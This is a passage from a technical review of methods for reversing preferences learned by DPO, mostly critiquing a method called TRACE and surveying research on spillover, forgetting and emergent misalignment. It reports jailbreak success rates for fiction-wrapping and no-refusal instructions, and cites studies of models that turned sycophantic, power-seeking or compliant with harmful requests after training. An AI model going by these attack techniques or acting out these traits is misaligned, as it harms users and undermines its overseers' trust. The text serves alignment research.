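They trained one model by DPO on the old policy's labels and another on the new policy's labels. They then applied TRACE and U2A to the second model, with the old policy as the target, to see whether it would behave like the first. The first model therefore serves as a known end state for the reversal. This is a strict test of inversion but not of removal, because the first model learned from opposite labels on the changed pairs instead of never seeing those pairs.

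The test's target is the old policy in the paper's text, but the new policy in the caption of the results table and the instructions to the human annotators. It is therefore unclear which policy the models had been turned toward when they were scored.

The conference version changed the score of the retrained model, with large consequences for how good TRACE looks.

| Model | Agreement with target policy, first version | Agreement, conference version |
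|---|---|---|
| Retrained on corrected labels | 100.0% | 73.8% |
| TRACE | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| U2A | 54.7% | 55.8% |

TRACE covers 34% of the distance from U2A to retraining in the first version's figures and 80% in the later ones, although its own score is 70% in both. The retrained model probably scored 100% at first because it served as the standard for agreement. The later figures are more useful because they measure the share of answers that the judge found compliant. By that measure, even the retrained model breaks the policy in about a quarter of its answers. However, GPT-4o both sorted the training pairs and judged the answers, so it may reward habits that the model learned from GPT-4o's sorting mistakes. The tables also omit how often the models complied before the update, so readers can't calculate how much of TRACE's 70% was there from the start.

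More pairs raised agreement, which for Llama 3.1 went from 55.9% with 5,000 pairs to 65.5% with 10,000 and 70.7% with 20,000. DPO on the judge's labels, without triage or weighting, reached only 52.2% with 20,000. This is hard to reconcile with the 73.8% for the retrained model, because that model was also trained on GPT-4o's labels. The repository contains no explanation for the difference between the two DPO runs, so TRACE's lead over the weaker one is poor evidence that triage caused the gain.

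TRACE also tolerated some mistakes by the judge. When Sen Sharma and colleagues flipped 20% of the triage labels, TRACE's agreement fell to 61.5%, still above the 55.8% that U2A reached with correct labels. Agreement for retraining fell more, from 73.8% to 62.4%.

### What human judges preferred

As a check that doesn't depend on GPT-4o, human annotators compared answers from all three models without knowing which model wrote each one, and picked the answer that best followed the policy.

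| Comparison | PKU-SafeRLHF | SynthValueBench |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE preferred to U2A | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| Retrained model preferred to TRACE | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Retrained model preferred to U2A | 87.1% | 92.4% |

The first figure, 81.8%, is TRACE's win rate against U2A. The project page wrongly interprets it as the share of the gap between U2A and full retraining that TRACE closes, but the comparison doesn't involve the retrained model. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of that share. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the log-odds are 1.91 for the retrained model over U2A, 1.50 for TRACE over U2A and 0.76 for the retrained model over TRACE. Under the model, the last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 2.26, so the estimate depends on which comparison is used. TRACE closes between 60% and 79% of the gap on this dataset, and between 57% and 70% on SynthValueBench.

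The reversal was less robust than retraining when users tried to get around the policy. Wrapping a harmful request in a fictional story succeeded 27.3% of the time against TRACE, 24.6% against U2A and 11.3% against the retrained model. Instructions not to refuse succeeded 19.7%, 21.3% and 12.8% of the time, respectively. The story attack therefore worked more than twice as often against TRACE as against the retrained model, and U2A resisted it slightly better than TRACE did, although the caption to these results in the first version describes TRACE's resilience as "nearly indistinguishable" from that of retraining.

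### Small losses and a larger one

Sen Sharma and colleagues also ran four general benchmarks. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models, with 95% confidence intervals of at most ±1.3 points.

| Benchmark | Dataset used for the update | Before | TRACE | U2A | Retraining |
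|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | PKU-SafeRLHF | 31.6 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 32.1 |
| GPQA | SynthValueBench | 31.6 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 31.2 |
| MMLU | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.6 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| MMLU | SynthValueBench | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| HellaSwag | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.4 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | SynthValueBench | 81.4 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
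| GSM8K | SynthValueBench | 70.4 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 70.1 |

TRACE lowered HellaSwag scores by 3.2 and 4.1 points, well outside the confidence intervals, and retraining caused no such drop. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about 6 to 7% of its advantage over guessing. The first version calls TRACE's losses negligible, and Sen Sharma and colleagues write in the conference abstract that it works "without degrading general utility". Both descriptions are fair for MMLU and GSM8K, but not for HellaSwag. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the drop in TRACE's GPQA score was also outside the confidence intervals, and its HellaSwag loss was larger than U2A's.

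The repository describes the HellaSwag drop as favourable "given the 81.8% policy adherence gain", but the 81.8% is again the win rate against U2A. A developer would need to compare the drop with the increase in compliance over the original model, and the tables do not include that increase.

GPT-4o graded the answers to these benchmarks, so part of the drop could come from how the model now words its answers. A model that has learned to add caveats may not choose one continuation even if it still gives the right one the highest probability. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four options would settle this.

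### Separating flipping from NPO

The conference version includes an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one component at a time. It used Llama 3.1 and PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Version | Policy agreement | MMLU | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACE | 70.7% | 70.2% | 27.3% |
| Without triage | 58.1% | 70.2% | 24.6% |
| Without weighting | 62.8% | 69.5% | 32.1% |
| Without the KL penalty | 71.5% | 64.1% | 29.8% |

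The version without triage applied NPO to all pairs, and its agreement was 12.6 points lower than full TRACE's. Sorting and flipping together therefore add a lot to NPO. But NPO on all pairs also pushes down chosen answers that still comply with the policy, which would lower agreement by itself. No version flips pairs without also using NPO, and none uses NPO on the conflicting pairs alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the 12.6 points comes from raising the old rejected answers and how much from no longer pushing down compliant ones. Testing flipping and NPO separately on the same invert group would separate the two effects.

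There are two further reasons for caution. In the first version of their paper, Sen Sharma and colleagues write that they evaluated TRACE with corrections from a language model, which would mean the punish group did not use NPO. The repository lists those corrections as a separate variant but gives the same capability scores. Also, the ablation table covers only Llama 3.1, but its MMLU and attack figures for full TRACE match the averages for all three models, and those for the version without triage match U2A's. The table's last two columns may therefore not be separate measurements.

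Removing the KL penalty raised agreement by only 0.8 points and lowered the MMLU score by 6.1 points, so without the penalty the update considerably damaged general capability.

### Penalising drift on a retain set

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. At each position in a retained answer, TRACE compares the next-token probabilities of the frozen tuned model with those of the model it is updating:

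KL = sum over tokens of π_ref(token) · log[π_ref(token)/π(token)]

The penalty weights each term by the frozen model's probability, so it mostly protects tokens that were already likely. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 45% and the other tokens share the difference in proportion, the penalty is 0.45. If the probability instead falls from 1% to 0.5%, the penalty is only 0.002. An unusual but good line of criticism could therefore become half as likely while adding almost nothing to the penalty.

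The two models are identical at the start, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty therefore has no effect on the first step and pulls the model back only after it has drifted. It also applies only to the stored prompts and answers. The retain group in TRACE consists of safety comparisons, which contain little about everyday scenes. This may be why the HellaSwag score fell despite the penalty.

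The penalty also preserves any flattery in the retain set, as NPO's retain loss does, and in TRACE a single mistake by the judge can put a flattering comment there. A wrong label in the retain group can therefore do more harm than leaving the pair out.

### Replaying good examples

Replay mixes examples of behaviour worth keeping into the new training data. For preference pairs, the obvious choice is to keep training on good pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, but the effect depends on the reference model. If the reference is the tuned model, every good pair starts at a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, so replay makes the preference stronger than it was. If the reference is the pre-DPO model, a good pair with a margin of 3 starts at a weight of only 0.05, which rises if the margin falls, so replay acts more to preserve the preference than to strengthen it.

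The best recent evidence on how widely replay protects a model's existing abilities comes from supervised fine-tuning, not preference reversal. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on a new task, then tested them on four older tasks missing from the replay data. The next table shows the largest model's average change in accuracy when it learned C-STANCE, which involves identifying opinions in text.

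| Training data | New task | Older tasks not in the replay data |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | about +28 points | −4.3 points |
| With replay of one old task | about +28 points | −4.0 points |
| With replay of four old tasks | about +28 points | +0.9 points |
| With four old tasks, examples written by the model | about +28 points | +1.1 points |

Replaying a single task barely protected the others, while replaying four different tasks prevented a loss on average. For the poem pairs, this suggests replaying arithmetic, factual questions and ordinary conversation rather than many other writing tasks, though nobody has shown that the result holds for reversed preferences.

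The last row is useful to people who have a model's weights but not its training data, because a frozen copy of the model can generate the replay examples. However, the copy still flatters, so they would have to exclude prompts that invite feedback, or training on the replay examples would reinforce the flattery.

When the number of training examples is fixed, adding replay examples leaves fewer for the new task. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 examples from a medical question-answering task with replay examples that the model had answered itself, the largest drop on an older task shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on the medical task also shrank, from 1.2 to 0.5 points. Similarly, if replay examples replaced some of the flipped pairs in a reversal, the margin would move less.

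### Restricting the update itself

TRACE uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) by default, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 17 million entries. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, which at rank 16 have about 131,000 entries between them, less than 1% as many. The update can move the weights in only a few directions, and an engineer can remove it later to restore the original model.

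But changes in only a few directions can seriously damage a model. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made safety-tuned models unsafe and then tried to make them safe again. Repairing a Llama 3.1 model with LoRA lowered its average utility score from 77.5 to 55.8. IA3, a still smaller update that only rescales some of the model's internal signals, hardly affected utility but in several cases did little to restore safety. Gemma 2's utility stayed fairly stable. LoRA's small size therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect on behaviour, and the same method can harm one model but not another.

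Another approach is to remove the part of each step that conflicts with retained behaviour. Let g be the gradient of the reversal loss and r the gradient of the loss on the retain set. A small step against g changes the retain loss by −η g · r, which is an increase when g · r is negative. In that case, the engineer replaces g with

g′ = g − [(g · r)/(r · r)] r

For example, if g = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1), their dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The update moves as far as before in the first direction but no longer moves in the second, where it would have raised the retain loss.

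This protects the average retain loss for a very small step. A larger step can still raise it because the gradient changes along the way, and an optimiser such as Adam can bring back the conflict by rescaling the corrected step. The correction also uses only the average gradient, r. If a step makes one retained example much worse and another much better, the two effects can cancel in r, in which case the projection doesn't prevent the harm to the first example.

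TRACE has a cruder version of this safeguard. It sets negative weights to zero, which drops every pair whose gradient conflicts with the gold batch. A third of that batch comes from the retain group. TRACE drops the whole pair instead of just the conflicting part of its gradient, and it checks for conflicts only once, before training starts. The experiments do not include projection, so they don't show which approach works better.

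The learning rate can matter as much as any of these restrictions. When Cho and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,024 examples from C-STANCE, a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ raised its score on the new task by 12 points, and the model still got right 97% of the older-task questions it had answered correctly before. At 10⁻⁵, it got slightly worse at the new task and retained only 33% of those correct answers. These figures are averages of two runs, and the best rate depends on the method, so they don't establish which rate to use with LoRA or DPO. But they are a reason to try a lower learning rate before concluding that a reversal has to damage the model.

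### Right answers that turn wrong

All the capability scores above are averages, and an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. If a model forgets how to solve 40 problems and learns to solve 40 others, its score doesn't change, but a user who relied on the first 40 is worse off.

In *FlipGuard* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues counted negative flips, the prompts on which preference tuning made a model's answer worse. After they tuned Mistral 7B with PPO on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo gave the tuned model a win rate of 56.0% but judged 24.1% of the answers worse than before. With DPO on UltraFeedback, 39.9% of the answers got worse.

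The proposed remedy is a supervised term that applies only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was at the start. It reduced negative flips on UltraFeedback to 31.9% and raised the win rate from 35.4% to 45.9%. In a reversal of the poem pairs, the term would apply only if the frank comment fell below its starting probability. It would help prevent both comments from becoming rare together, without pushing up frank comments whose probability hasn't fallen.

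*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of change separately on tests with right and wrong answers. Forgetting is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Backward transfer is the share that changed from wrong to right. The change in accuracy equals backward transfer minus forgetting, so it does not show how large either one is.

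Some of these changes come from guessing. If the accuracies before and after are a and b on a test with k options, and the model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer, the expected share of right-to-wrong changes from guessing is

(1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

TRACE's HellaSwag score fell from 81.4% to 78.2%, so at least 3.2% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong, but the real figure could be far higher. Guessing alone would be expected to change about 1.4% of the questions in each direction. The apparent stability of MMLU is similarly uncertain, since a drop of 0.4 points could mean that 1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 0.6% from wrong to right, or that 8% and 7.6% did.

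Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when a model loses correct answers. Cho and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 256 medical questions and then tested it on 512 questions from each of four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers, or roughly 73 out of 2,048, went from right to wrong, while 3.61% went from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

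Harmon and colleagues point out that a model that no longer gives an answer may still know it but fail to produce it in response to that prompt. Random sampling also changes some answers from one run to the next, so before attributing lost answers to the reversal, an engineer should run the unchanged model twice and count how many answers change.

### Several reversals in a row, and single pairs

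A company's policies can change many times, so a model may need repeated reversals. The MUSE benchmark tests successive requests to remove news articles and books, not preferences. In its original 2024 comparison, models generally lost more utility as the requests accumulated. The closest newer evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who tested six fine-tuning methods on four safety-tuned models in rounds of misalignment and repair. They found that DPO repaired the models most effectively but reduced their utility, and that earlier rounds had residual effects on later ones. However, they retrained general safety behaviour and did not reverse specific preference pairs.

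Sen Sharma and colleagues apply TRACE once, to a model trained directly on one policy with DPO. They don't use TRACE to move the same model from the old policy to the new one and back, which would show whether the method's side effects accumulate.

The choice of reference model could make such losses hard to notice. If every round uses the latest model as its reference, the KL penalty limits only new drift, not the damage from earlier rounds. Suppose each of five rounds lowers the HellaSwag score by 3 points and the losses add up. The total loss is 15 points, but each round's before-and-after comparison shows only 3. Keeping the original model as the reference would prevent this, but it would also pull the model back towards the preferences that earlier rounds reversed. To avoid that, the engineer would have to sort the pairs again before each round and leave the earlier reversals out of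 the penalty.

None of these studies reverses a single pair or a handful of pairs. TRACE's smallest reported run used 5,000 pairs, and Feng and colleagues worked with groups because one example had almost no measurable effect on the weights. Small reversals may well do less damage to general capability, but ordinary benchmark averages would be a poor way to measure that damage. TRACE's MMLU scores have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, or more than 100 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, an update using 256 medical questions changed about 7% of the answers on unrelated tasks, so even a small update needs a check of individual answers.

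## How far does a reversal spread to related preferences?

An engineer who flips several hundred preference pairs about poems wants the model to become frank about other poems too, and about the same poems when users word the request differently. If the reversal doesn't spread that far, the model changes only how it responds to the wording it was trained on. But if it spreads too far, the model can become harsh about everything, including a child's first poems. Nobody appears to have measured how far such a reversal spreads. The available evidence comes from the mathematics of small updates and from related experiments, mostly on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

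### Predicting spillover from gradients

A pair-flipping step on pair i changes the parameters by −η σ(mᵢ) ∇mᵢ, where ∇mᵢ is the direction that raises the pair's margin fastest. If the step is small enough, the margin of another pair j changes by about

−η σ(mᵢ) ∇mᵢ · ∇mⱼ

Dividing this by the change in pair i's own margin gives the spillover ratio:

cos(∇mᵢ, ∇mⱼ) · |∇mⱼ| / |∇mᵢ|

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If the gradients have equal norms, the ratio equals the cosine. The table uses invented cosines to show what happens to three other pairs when the margin of a poem pair falls by 3.

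| Other pair (chosen / rejected) | Cosine with the poem pair | Change in its margin |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering / frank comment on an essay | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Full / brief answer to a chemistry question | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Pointing out / ignoring an error in a proof | −0.3 | +0.9 |

The weight σ(mᵢ) cancels in the ratio, so for the same fall in the target margin, a reversal by gradient ascent should spread as far to related preferences as one by flipping.

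Each margin gradient is the difference between the gradients of two answers, so what the answers share largely cancels out. Two pairs about poems can therefore have almost unrelated margin gradients if one contrasts flattery with frankness and the other contrasts rhyme with free verse. NPO doesn't subtract the gradient of a second answer, so it can affect unrelated text in more ways.

Spillover can be much larger when the engineer reverses many pairs together. Suppose 300 poem pairs have gradients of equal norm, with a cosine of 0.2 between any two of them and 0.05 between each of them and the chemistry pair. Averaging the 300 gradients mostly cancels the parts specific to each pair and keeps the part they share. When the margins of the poem pairs fall by 3, the chemistry margin falls by about 0.74, compared with 0.15 when the engineer reverses a single pair. The margin of a new poem pair,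 with the same cosine of 0.2 to the others, falls by almost 3, compared with 0.6. The wanted spread to new poems and the unwanted spread to chemistry both grow about fivefold because both come from the shared part of the gradients.

### Where the approximation breaks down

Ren and Sutherland derive a similar formula for the change in an answer's log-probability. Its error at each step is proportional to the square of the learning rate η, so doubling the learning rate roughly quadruples the error. They illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. Training a model to label an image of a 4 correctly also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the model represents the two shapes similarly.

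One way to add up the effects of many steps is to assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. This may not hold over a long reversal. The gradients change direction as the parameters change, so the cosines between them at the start may be out of date by the time the target margin has fallen by 3.

The optimiser also matters, because Adam rescales its steps so they no longer point along the raw gradient. With LoRA, only the gradients with respect to the added matrices are relevant, and two pairs may be more similar or less similar by that measure than in the full model. A simple way to avoid both problems is to take a few real training steps on a copy of the model and measure how other margins change.

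Even an accurate forecast of margins doesn't say which comment the model will favour, or whether likelihood displacement will make both rare.

### How well similarity predicts the spread of edits

The best tests of gradient similarity come from model editing, which changes a single fact in a model's weights. Researchers call the resulting changes in other answers ripple effects. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines GradSim as the cosine between the gradients of two facts. GradSim correlated at up to 0.85 with the size of the change among facts that should have changed along with the edited one, but showed no significant correlation among facts that should have stayed the same.

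Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested GradSim again on 1,000 pairs of edited and control facts for each of three models. On the largest, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between GradSim and the changes in the control facts was 0.31 to 0.47. Their own measure, the cosine between the model's internal states for the two facts at one layer, reached 0.70 to 0.88 and took much less computation. However, they selected the pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for randomly chosen facts. They also measured only the size of each change, whereas an engineer reversing flattery needs to know whether the model is becoming harsher or kinder.

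When Qin, Zhang and colleagues edited models to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated facts had very similar gradients. A preference reversal could fail in the same way if the model responds alike to "be honest about my poem" and "please don't be too honest about my poem". In a bilingual model, edits in one language often failed to carry over to the other, and the gradient similarity between languages was close to zero. A model that has become frank in English may therefore still flatter in Chinese, although newer multilingual models may share more between languages.

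In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove biological knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With every method, accuracy fell most on topics close to the target and less on more distant ones. The pattern differed between methods but was nearly identical across models, which suggests that the choice of method affects the spread more than the choice of model does.

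These studies concern facts. For preferences, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one, and that the gradient from one pair affected related answers in other pairs. The basic mechanism therefore operates in DPO too, but this doesn't show that cosine similarity can predict how far its effects spread.

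### Opinions that change only on the surface

Opinions are more like preferences than facts about citizenship are, because people usually give reasons for their opinions. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), Cao, Yin and colleagues tried to reverse what models say about the political positions of 261 public figures. They used 2,178 recorded opinions and eight editing methods, including DPO, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

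The edits often changed only the stated position. After one edit, a Mistral model said that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then cited her work on an assault weapons ban. Other answers gave the new position without any evidence. The edited models could supply evidence that matched the new position when the prompt asked for it, but they often didn't do so by default.

A poem reversal could fail in the same way. The model might open with "This draft needs work" and then praise the imagery for three paragraphs. A test that scores only the first sentence would count this response as frank. The comparison is imperfect, though, because these edits changed what a model says about other people's views, not which answers it favours.

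### Training on one bias changes others

The closest evidence on how the effects of DPO spread across topics comes from research on social bias. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 7,694 pairs about gender, then tested them on other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance.

The pairs came from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. One question is which of two preschool teachers, a man and a woman, is good at the job. The right answer is "Not answerable" in the ambiguous version, which lacks the information needed to choose, and one of the two teachers in the version that includes it.

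With both versions combined, accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5% for Mistral, 7.6% for Llama 3.1 and 3.7% for Qwen2.5. Part of Mistral's gain came from giving its answer in the required format more often.

On ambiguous questions alone, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. Llama 3.1 also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. These losses did not show up in the combined scores because the gains on the other questions were larger.

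The training pairs may explain this pattern. Half rewarded naming a person when the text supported it, and half rewarded declining to answer when it didn't. If questions about appearance resemble the first half more closely, training could make the model more likely to name someone without evidence. Paraschou and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their accuracy measure counts stereotyped and anti-stereotyped wrong answers the same, so the drop shows that the models guessed more often, but not necessarily that they became more prejudiced.

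For the poem pairs, the equivalent risk is that frankness improves on average but gets worse in some cases. A model might correctly criticise more bad poems but also start inventing faults in good ones.

### Labels can carry traits that the text doesn't mention

Preference labels can also teach behaviour that nobody intended. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that after DPO, the openly published model OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It had almost never done so before DPO. The causes included preference pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

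In one experiment, researchers used the model's internal activations to rank the 378,341 training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two answers matched the unwanted change. They then either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%, while swapping their labels cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. Swapping was more effective because it trained the model against the behaviour instead of only omitting the pairs that had encouraged it. The effect reached prompts outside the modified pairs, so swapping labels can produce the intended spread. However, this was a new training run, and the effects of a later update to the finished model might spread differently.

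In that case, a careful reader could have spotted many of the bad pairs. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether labels can transmit a trait when the text gives no sign of it. The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, one as a student and one as a judge. The student's instructions did not mention animals, and it wrote five answers to each prompt, such as a request to continue a list of numbers.

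The judge measured each answer's log-probability under an ordinary system prompt and under one that described the judge as loving a particular animal, such as cats. The answer whose log-probability rose most under the second prompt became the chosen answer, and the one whose log-probability rose least became the rejected answer. Magistrali and colleagues used DPO to train one copy of the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They trained a control student on pairs the judge had selected without the animal prompt.

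They then asked each student to pick its favourite animal from five options, in 50 wordings. The table shows the shift in preference for the target animal. The published results give no unit for the shifts, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing conditions. The last column shows how often the student with normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student with swapped labels did.

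| Target animal | Normal labels vs control | Swapped labels vs control | Difference | Normal ahead of swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

For cats and lions, the same number lists shifted the student in opposite directions depending on which list was labeled "chosen", so the labels must have made the difference. For pandas, the 52% result is indistinguishable from chance.

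The first-order account may explain this, though the experiment did not measure gradients. If the gradients of thousands of number pairs share even a small component with the gradient for liking cats, averaging them preserves that component while much of the rest cancels.

The effect depended on access to the judge's log-probabilities. When the judge read two answers and chose one, the student with normal labels came out ahead on only 0%, 12% and 34% of the questions for the three animals, the opposite of the expected direction. A judge with a stronger built-in bias gave mixed results. A second round of DPO weakened the effect for all three animals, although a second round of supervised fine-tuning strengthened it. The student and judge were also copies of the same model, which earlier work had found to favour this kind of transfer.

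The student with swapped labels started from the neutral model, so the experiment doesn't show whether swapping the labels would undo a preference for cats that a model had already learned. It does suggest that flipping a set of pairs may reverse every trait the labels consistently favored, including traits no one knows about. If the annotators who preferred flattering comments also tended to prefer long or neatly formatted ones, flipping their labels would also discourage length and neat formatting.

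### Narrow training with broad effects

Some updates spread far beyond the subject of their training data. In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it behave badly on topics unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their most informative control, in which they presented the same code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so what spread was something the model learned from the code's context rather than the code itself.

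The same paper traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning and seem to represent a kind of persona. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model without this fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients lowered the rate only to 26.6%. Projecting a reversal's gradient may therefore fail to contain its spread, although projecting against a retain set is a different operation.

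In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates misbehaviour that was already present, misbehaviour within the trained subject, and new misbehaviour outside that subject. Tests of only the finished model mix all three. The reason for the broad spread remains unsettled.

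*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier work had implied. A few good examples at first seemed to restore a misaligned model almost immediately, but the difference in length between good and bad answers explained most of the apparent recovery. Similarly, if the flattering comments in the poem pairs run to three paragraphs and the frank ones to two sentences, the model might only learn to write less, which would be easy to mistake for a reversal.

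Training on bad answers is an imperfect stand-in for reversing a preference. These experiments usually fine-tune a model on single texts, so there is no second answer to cancel out the features both would share. Insecure code also suggests a careless or malicious author, while a frank comment on a poem doesn't. A reversal may also partly return a model to behaviour it showed before preference tuning, instead of teaching it something it rarely did. The experiments show that narrow data can have broad effects, but an engineer can't use them to predict how broad the effects of flipping the poem pairs would be.

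### How large is typical spillover?

A broader survey of traits gives a better idea of how large the spread usually is. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised each of 24 traits in turn, including sycophancy, power-seeking and caring about the user, and measured the effect on the others. They tested two Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters and a Nemotron model with 120 billion, using prompting, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning, but not DPO.

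The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait. Some side effects were hard to foresee. For instance, training on cooperative answers made all three models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Much of the spillover from supervised fine-tuning depended little on which trait the training targeted. The average effect of training on other traits predicted the effect of a new run with a rank correlation of 0.58. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, caring about the user fell by 0.99 standard deviations on average, whatever trait the training targeted, and by 0.34 even after training on neutral data. If a model becomes colder after a reversal of flattery, the cause may therefore be fine-tuning in general rather than the training against flattery.

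The results also complicate the gradient account. The inner product of two gradients is the same in either order, so if the gradients have equal norms, reversing pair i should affect pair j as much as reversing j affects i. For supervised fine-tuning, the effect of one trait on another barely predicted the effect in the opposite direction, with a rank correlation of 0.18. For reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56. Engineers therefore can't assume that effects between traits are symmetric, although this isn't a strict test of the formula because Hunter and colleagues trained on one set of examples and measured behaviour on another.

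Sycophancy tended to rise and fall with narcissism, risk-taking and power-seeking, while agreeableness and caring about the user formed a separate group. Flattery and kindness may therefore be separable in these models, which is somewhat encouraging for the poem case. But most runs raised a trait instead of lowering it, and each used a single random seed, so they don't show that a model can lose its flattery and stay kind.

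### A test for spillover

An engineer can choose test pairs by changing one feature of the target at a time. Cao and colleagues do this for opinions by testing the same person on another issue and another person on the same issue. The table shows such pairs for a reversal that should make the model comment frankly on poems.

| Test set | Comparison | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Flattering or frank comment after a reworded request | Frankness rises about as much as on the target pairs |
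| Near neighbours | Flattering or frank comment on an essay | Depends on the policy |
| Same topic, different choice | Rhymed or unrhymed revision of a poem | No change |
| Opposed preference | Encouragement or criticism when the user asks for encouragement | The model still prefers encouragement |
| Unrelated controls | Full or brief answer to a chemistry question | No change |

The company has to decide before the test whether it wants the reversal to spread to essays, or it will be tempted to call any result a success. The opposed preferences are the most important guard against general harshness. They should include requests for accurate information as well as encouragement, since Shapira and colleagues found that making a model less deferential can also make it less willing to accept good information.

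In addition to the usual checks of margins and log-probabilities, a judge should score the model's new answers in full, since an answer may open frankly and then turn to praise. Another useful test is whether the model abandons its criticism when the user pushes back, for example by replying that everyone else loved the poem.

A second model, trained for the same number of steps on the same pairs with randomly shuffled labels, shows how much change comes from fine-tuning itself. If the chemistry margins fall by 0.4 after the reversal and by 0.3 in the shuffled run, only about 0.1 of the fall comes from the direction of the labels. The update still causes the other 0.3, and choosing different pairs probably wouldn't avoid it, but a lower learning rate might.

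Methods should be compared at the same change in the target margin. Suppose flipping lowers the target poem margins by 3 and the essay margins by 0.9, while another method lowers them by 1 and 0.5. The other method has more spillover relative to its target change, 50% compared with 30% for flipping. Its essay margins fall less only because it changed the target less.

The test pairs should also include flattering comments that are shorter than the frank ones, so that a new preference for short comments isn't mistaken for frankness. Results for good and bad poems should be reported separately. If the model criticises 30% more of the bad poems and 30% more of the good ones, the average shows a large gain in frankness, but the model is no better at telling good poems from bad.

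## Is the old preference erased or only suppressed?

The tests described so far score what a model writes or the probabilities it assigns. A model can pass them if the reversal erased the old preference, so that the weights no longer contain what the pairs taught. It can also pass if the reversal only suppressed the preference, leaving the old weight changes in place and adding new ones that override them.

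The model should still be able to flatter on request, so erasing the preference means removing only what made flattery the default. Most evidence on erasure concerns facts and stored texts. The exceptions are two studies of DPO and toxicity, but neither reverses a preference that DPO taught.

### What each hypothesis predicts

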